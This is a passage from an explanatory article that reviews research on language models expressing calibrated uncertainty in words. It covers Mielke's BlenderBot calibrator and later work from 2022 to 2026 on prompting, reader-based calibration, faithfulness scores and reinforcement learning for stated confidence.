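| Hidden states for the answer | 0.0145 | 0.1628 |
| Hidden states for the question | 0.0061 | 0.1802 |
| Text of question and answer, read by BERT | 0.0156 | 0.1635 |
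| Nothing (constant guess of 4.8%) | about 0.023 | about 0.19 |

The question-only calibrator has the best ECE in the table but the worst log loss of the four trained models. Mielke and her co-authors concluded that questions alone predict correctness almost as reliably as the full calibrator does. This overstates the question-only calibrator's performance on log loss, where it improved on the constant guess less than half as much as the full calibrator did.

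The BERT result matters more for the study's original question, which was whether a chatbot has information about its own errors that it fails to express. BERT predicted correctness about as well as the full calibrator, using only the text of the question and answer and none of BlenderBot's hidden states. The two had different training data, so the comparison is not exact, but a separate model could evidently learn to recognise where BlenderBot was likely to be wrong. A separate analysis of short word sequences found some simple patterns. Questions that began with "Who" or "Which" were more likely to get wrong answers, while those containing "city is" were more likely to get right ones.

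The experiment showed that BlenderBot's errors were partly predictable and that the predictions could be used to improve its wording. Predicting the errors may not have required information from inside the chatbot, because a person who had graded thousands of its answers might have learned to do much the same.

In the abstract of the December 2020 preprint, Mielke and colleagues credited the models' internal representations with making accurate prediction possible. In the final abstract, they wrote only that the likelihood of correctness "can accurately be predicted", and they dropped "metacognition" from the title. The BERT result would be a good reason for the change, but this is an inference, since they do not explain it. In the body of the published paper, they still argue that the calibrator uses internal representations, because its 28 most optimistic predictions share no obvious surface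 pattern. This is weak evidence, since BERT could also have picked up patterns that are hard to see.

### Limits and next steps

Mielke and colleagues state that the system was not ready for practical use. Its confident answers were still wrong more often than right. They also warn that better calibration alone does not justify deploying such models for most purposes beyond entertainment and research, partly because chatbots have many problems besides inaccurate answers.

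They expected that a better calibrator could use more of the available information. For 5,000 questions, they had people label the original reply and the rewritten replies at all three confidence levels, producing about 60,000 sets of judgements. Other researchers can use these to test a new calibrator without collecting new labels. Facebook released the data through ParlAI, its software for dialogue research, and lists the study there among its safety projects.

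They also proposed training calibration into the chatbot itself instead of using the separate parts, so that its first reply would express the right level of confidence. The chatbot could be retrained on suitably worded answers, or unlikelihood training could lower the probability of replies whose confidence does not match their correctness. They suggested extending the approach to other faults, such as a chatbot contradicting itself or being about to say something insensitive, because acknowledging a problem might be easier than fixing it.

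## Research on uncertainty expressed in words, 2022 to 2026

Mielke's chatbot used a separate calibrator and a separate rewriter. As the next step, she and her colleagues proposed a single model that expresses the right level of confidence in its first reply, and several groups have since tried to build one.

### Asking the model for its own confidence

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, credit two 2022 papers with pioneering the expression of a model's uncertainty in natural language: Mielke's and *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans. Lin's group trained a single language model both to answer arithmetic problems and to state its confidence in the answers, so they needed no calibrator or rewriter. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, object that this training is expensive and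 that Lin's group concentrated on mathematics.

In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues also did without training and instead prompted chatbots for confidence scores. Wang and Zhang (2026) describe two of the prompts in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. With one, the model gives several possible answers and a probability for each, which helps reduce overconfidence because the model has to consider alternatives. With the other, the model expresses its confidence in a phrase, which the researchers convert to a number using values people have assigned to such phrases. Anyone can try these prompts on a commercial chatbot, whereas Mielke's group had to fine-tune BlenderBot.

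Prompting has not produced a dependable way to gauge a model's uncertainty. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that use only a model's visible output, on four models and four sets of questions, and no method was best in every case. Methods that combined several signals, such as a stated score and the agreement between repeated answers, did well in most conditions. They also warn that a stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication and so be a poor guide to the model's actual uncertainty.

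Mielke's group had changed the confidence of a chatbot's replies. In *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), Kaitlyn Zhou, Dan Jurafsky and Tatsunori Hashimoto instead put confident and hedged phrases into the prompt and measured how the models' answers changed. They attributed the changes to the models' imitation of their training text. Mielke had met a related problem when her control tokens changed the content of BlenderBot's answers as well as their tone. In both cases, a hedge can affect what a model says without reflecting any estimate of whether the answer is right.

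### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

All of this work dealt with short answers. A paragraph may contain a dozen claims, some more certain than others, so no single confidence label fits it. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) redefined Mielke's term for longer texts. They credit her group with establishing linguistic calibration for replies that make one claim, and they show that their definition reduces to hers in that case.

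Under the new definition, a model is linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if its text enables that reader to make calibrated forecasts. The reader first reads a text on some topic, then receives a related question and gives a probability to each possible answer. In one version of the definition, the requirement is

P(reader's top answer is right, given that the reader's probability for it is β) = β

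for every value of β. If a doctor reads many notes written by a model and comes away 60% sure of a diagnosis each time, about 60% of those diagnoses should be right.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, in two steps. They took questions from TriviaQA, which Mielke had also used, and turned each into a request for a paragraph on its subject. In the first step, they sampled several paragraphs per request from the model. A second model merged these into one paragraph and added confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the samples named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the merged paragraph would give those percentages as its confidence. They then fine-tuned Llama on the merged paragraphs to write this way unaided.

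The second step was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high reward. A simulated reader read each paragraph and forecast the answer to the original question. The main part of the reward was

reward = ln(probability the reader gave to the correct answer)

This formula gives the highest average reward when the paragraph leads the reader to a forecast that matches the model's actual chance of being right. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model's preferred one has a 60% chance of being right. If the paragraph leads the reader to a forecast of 60%, the average reward is 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 ≈ −0.67. If it leads the reader to 95%, the average falls to 0.6 × ln 0.95 + 0.4 × ln 0.05 ≈ −1.23, because the formula heavily penalizes confident errors.

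Human readers then replaced the simulated reader for the main test. They were told to ignore what they already knew and rely on the paragraph.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Readers' answers that were right | Readers' ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for correct content | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| After the first step | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| After both steps | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The differences in accuracy are within the margin of error, but the readers' calibration improved greatly. In the first row, accuracy and ECE add up to 100%, as they would if readers were certain of every answer, so people who read unhedged paragraphs evidently took them at face value.

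Paragraphs from GPT-4, the more capable model, led a simulated reader to more correct answers than the trained Llama's did (78% versus 65%), but to worse calibration (an ECE of 0.220 versus 0.108). Asking GPT-4 to state its uncertainty lowered the ECE only slightly, to 0.212. When Band and colleagues showed it eight examples of merged paragraphs, the ECE fell to 0.119.

Mielke's annotators judged whether a reply sounded confident. That label gives no probability, and it cannot show whether a reader noticed the hedge or connected it to the right claim. Readers' forecasts capture all of this, because a hedge improves the score only if it changes what readers believe. Many of the trained model's confidence statements were percentages, which made its readers' task easy. Its calibration was weaker on unfamiliar material. On biomedical questions, its expected calibration error rose to 0.342, although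 the version rewarded only for correct content had a much higher error of 0.620.

Once trained, this model needs no calibrator or rewriter, so it comes close to what Mielke's group proposed. Band and colleagues did not settle how well people and models agree on the meaning of expressions vaguer than percentages.

### What "possible" and "unlikely" mean

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions of probability. They compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and almost always agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

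The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent among the models and 37 percent among people. The human average is misleading because some people take "possible" to mean close to zero and others close to 50 percent. Many readers will therefore misunderstand a chatbot that uses the word to mean an even chance.

Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people did. They did the same for "likely" and "probable", but the difference was about two percentage points smaller on average. Petridis and colleagues regard this asymmetry as only suggestive, and it was not significant when they asked for explanations along with the numbers. Asking for explanations made each model's answers more consistent but increased the disagreement between models.

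A model may correctly define a word that expresses uncertainty when asked and still misuse it in an answer. To test how models use such words, Duan and colleagues compiled 115 expressions, along with the average probability that people assign to each, and prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use them when answering questions. They then checked whether the models were right more often when the answers used expressions to which people assign higher probabilities.

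The values people assigned to the expressions predicted errors better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. For GPT-4o, they outperformed two standard methods based on the model's token probabilities or repeated answers on science questions, but did worse than chance on school mathematics problems. In response, Duan and colleagues learned a value for each expression from how often a model's answers were right when it used that expression. This helps a program that screens the model's answers, but a person reading "very likely" will still understand it in the ordinary way unless told the learned value.

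### Faithfulness to the model's own uncertainty

The tests so far compare stated confidence with correctness. Liu and colleagues used a separate test in *MetaFaith*, which asks whether the wording matches the model's internal uncertainty, right or wrong. They call this faithful calibration. For each claim in a reply, another model rates how decisive the wording is, from 0 to 1. To estimate internal confidence, the researchers sample 20 more replies to the same question and find the share that agree with the claim. The score for a reply is

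faithfulness = 1 − average |decisiveness − internal confidence|

The two kinds of test can give opposite results. If a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and repeats this in all 20 additional replies, its internal confidence is 1. If it states the answer flatly, its decisiveness is 1 and its faithfulness is perfect, although the capital is Canberra. If it says "I'm not sure, but it might be Sydney", with a decisiveness of perhaps 0.3, its faithfulness falls to 0.3, but the reply is safer for the listener. A calibrator like Mielke's, which learns from graded answers, could detect such a consistent mistake and trigger the hedge.

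*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed with one another but were wrong, while its hidden state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty. A researcher who measured internal confidence from the hidden state could have judged an answer stated without hedging to be unfaithful, even though the samples agreed. Faithfulness scores therefore depend on which measure of internal uncertainty the researcher chooses.

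Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. They gave every level of internal confidence equal weight when averaging the faithfulness scores, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. Without special instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and they mostly sounded certain even when their sampled answers disagreed. Simple requests to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Two of the three established methods for matching confidence to accuracy made faithfulness much worse, with scores from 0.10 to 0.29.

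*MetaFaith* is also the name of the paper's remedy, a set of instructions that describe the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. On PopQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the instructions raised GPT-4o-Mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Without the description of self-awareness, the score still reached 0.68 or 0.69, so most of the improvement came from the advice on hedging. The scores are approximate, because the automatic ratings of decisiveness correlated with human ratings at only about 0.67.

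Liu and colleagues criticize Mielke's study for depending on internal representations, which users of commercial models often cannot obtain, and for using a limited scale for confidence and wording. The first criticism applies to the system she built, but she had already shown, in a comparison with BERT, that a calibrator could do about as well from the text alone. Her rewriter still required access to the chatbot's weights. The second criticism is fair, since her labels had only three levels of confidence. Liu's group also cites her study more favourably, as one of several suggesting that poor metacognition contributes to false and badly worded answers.

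In June 2026, some of the same researchers moved from prompting to training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had a model attach a confidence score to each sentence it wrote. The model produced several replies to every question, and the training favoured those that earned more reward than the group's average. The most important part of the reward was how closely the scores matched the model's internal confidence. The reward also covered correctness, so that the model would not benefit from giving wrong answers with scores that matched its internal confidence.

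Their method, which they abbreviate to RLMF, adds a second judgement. The model predicts what share of its own confidence scores are faithful, and the researchers compare the prediction with the measured share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − measured share)²

For replies with above-average faithfulness, they multiply that part of the learning signal by 1 + Z. If the measured share is 0.8, a prediction of 0.9 gives a multiplier of 1.99, while a prediction of 0.2 gives 1.64. Replies for which the model's prediction was more accurate therefore influence its training more.

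The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten sets, using a revised version of the faithfulness score.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RLMF | RLMF after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The last column shows results for replies in which another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, replaced the numerical scores with hedges. Liu and colleagues kept this step separate so they could adapt the wording to different readers without retraining the model, and because reinforcement learning tends to make a model reuse the same few phrases. Their trained model makes its own estimates, but the system still needs a separate step to rewrite the replies, as Mielke's did.

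They also tested three large commercial models with the *MetaFaith* instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61, all below the trained small models. The comparison favours the small models, which were trained for this test, while the large ones were only prompted. The trained Llama was more faithful than Gemini 3.1 Pro but answered only 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 78% for Gemini. These results may not hold for newer models, such as the several OpenAI successors to GPT-5 that Petridis and colleagues included in their August 2026 study of probability words.

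### Confidence at the end or doubt along the way

Recent models often reason at length before they answer, so they can express doubt before settling on an answer. In April 2026, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, compared two ways to train a model to do this. In the first, the model finishes its answer and then states a confidence score p between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 2p − p² and a wrong one earns −p². If the answer has a chance q of being right, the average reward is

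q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

which is highest when p = q. The model therefore does best by reporting the true chance.

After this training, the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score is more informative, because a constant guess can achieve a low ECE. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A constant guess of 35.8% would score 0.358 × 0.642 ≈ 0.230, while the trained model scored a better 0.166. Its stated probabilities therefore helped distinguish better answers from worse ones, without a separate calibrator.

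In the second approach, the model inserts an "uncertain" marker at any point in its reasoning where it may be going wrong. A program can respond by looking up the missing fact before the model commits itself. A correct answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer loses 2 points without the marker and earns 0 with it. If the marker makes no difference to the answer, it pays to use it when

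3.5q > 5q − 2(1 − q)

or when the chance of being right is below about 57%. The penalty for silent errors thus encourages the model to flag its doubts, while the lower reward for flagged correct answers discourages it from flagging everything.

On a set of development questions, the original system triggered a search for only 15.1% of its wrong answers, and the trained system did so for 88.2%. This result also depended on a small additional model, which used the hidden states around the marker to determine whether to search. Mielke's calibrator did much the same job. Across six sets of questions, the trained model put the marker in 58.7% of its wrong answers, up from 38.0%. Its accuracy also rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that increase may be due to formatting, because the original model gave a final answer in the required form only 58.9% of the time, while the trained one almost always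 did.

Guo and colleagues consider the two signals complementary. A final score helps a person or program decide whether to trust an answer, but it comes after any mistake has been made. A marker shows where to intervene but gives no probability for the answer as a whole. Both signals are artificial, and neither approach trains the model to phrase doubts as a person would.

Guo and colleagues also examined the model's hidden states when it states its score. Before training, these leaned towards high confidence whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, the states for doubtful answers had moved towards low confidence, while much of the model's internal organization stayed the same. They conclude that the original model already contained weak information about when it was likely to be wrong, and that training taught it to report this. Mielke had asked whether chatbots lack such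 information or fail to express it, and for this model their conclusion favours the second explanation. The evidence is indirect, because the model could also have learned new signs of error during training.
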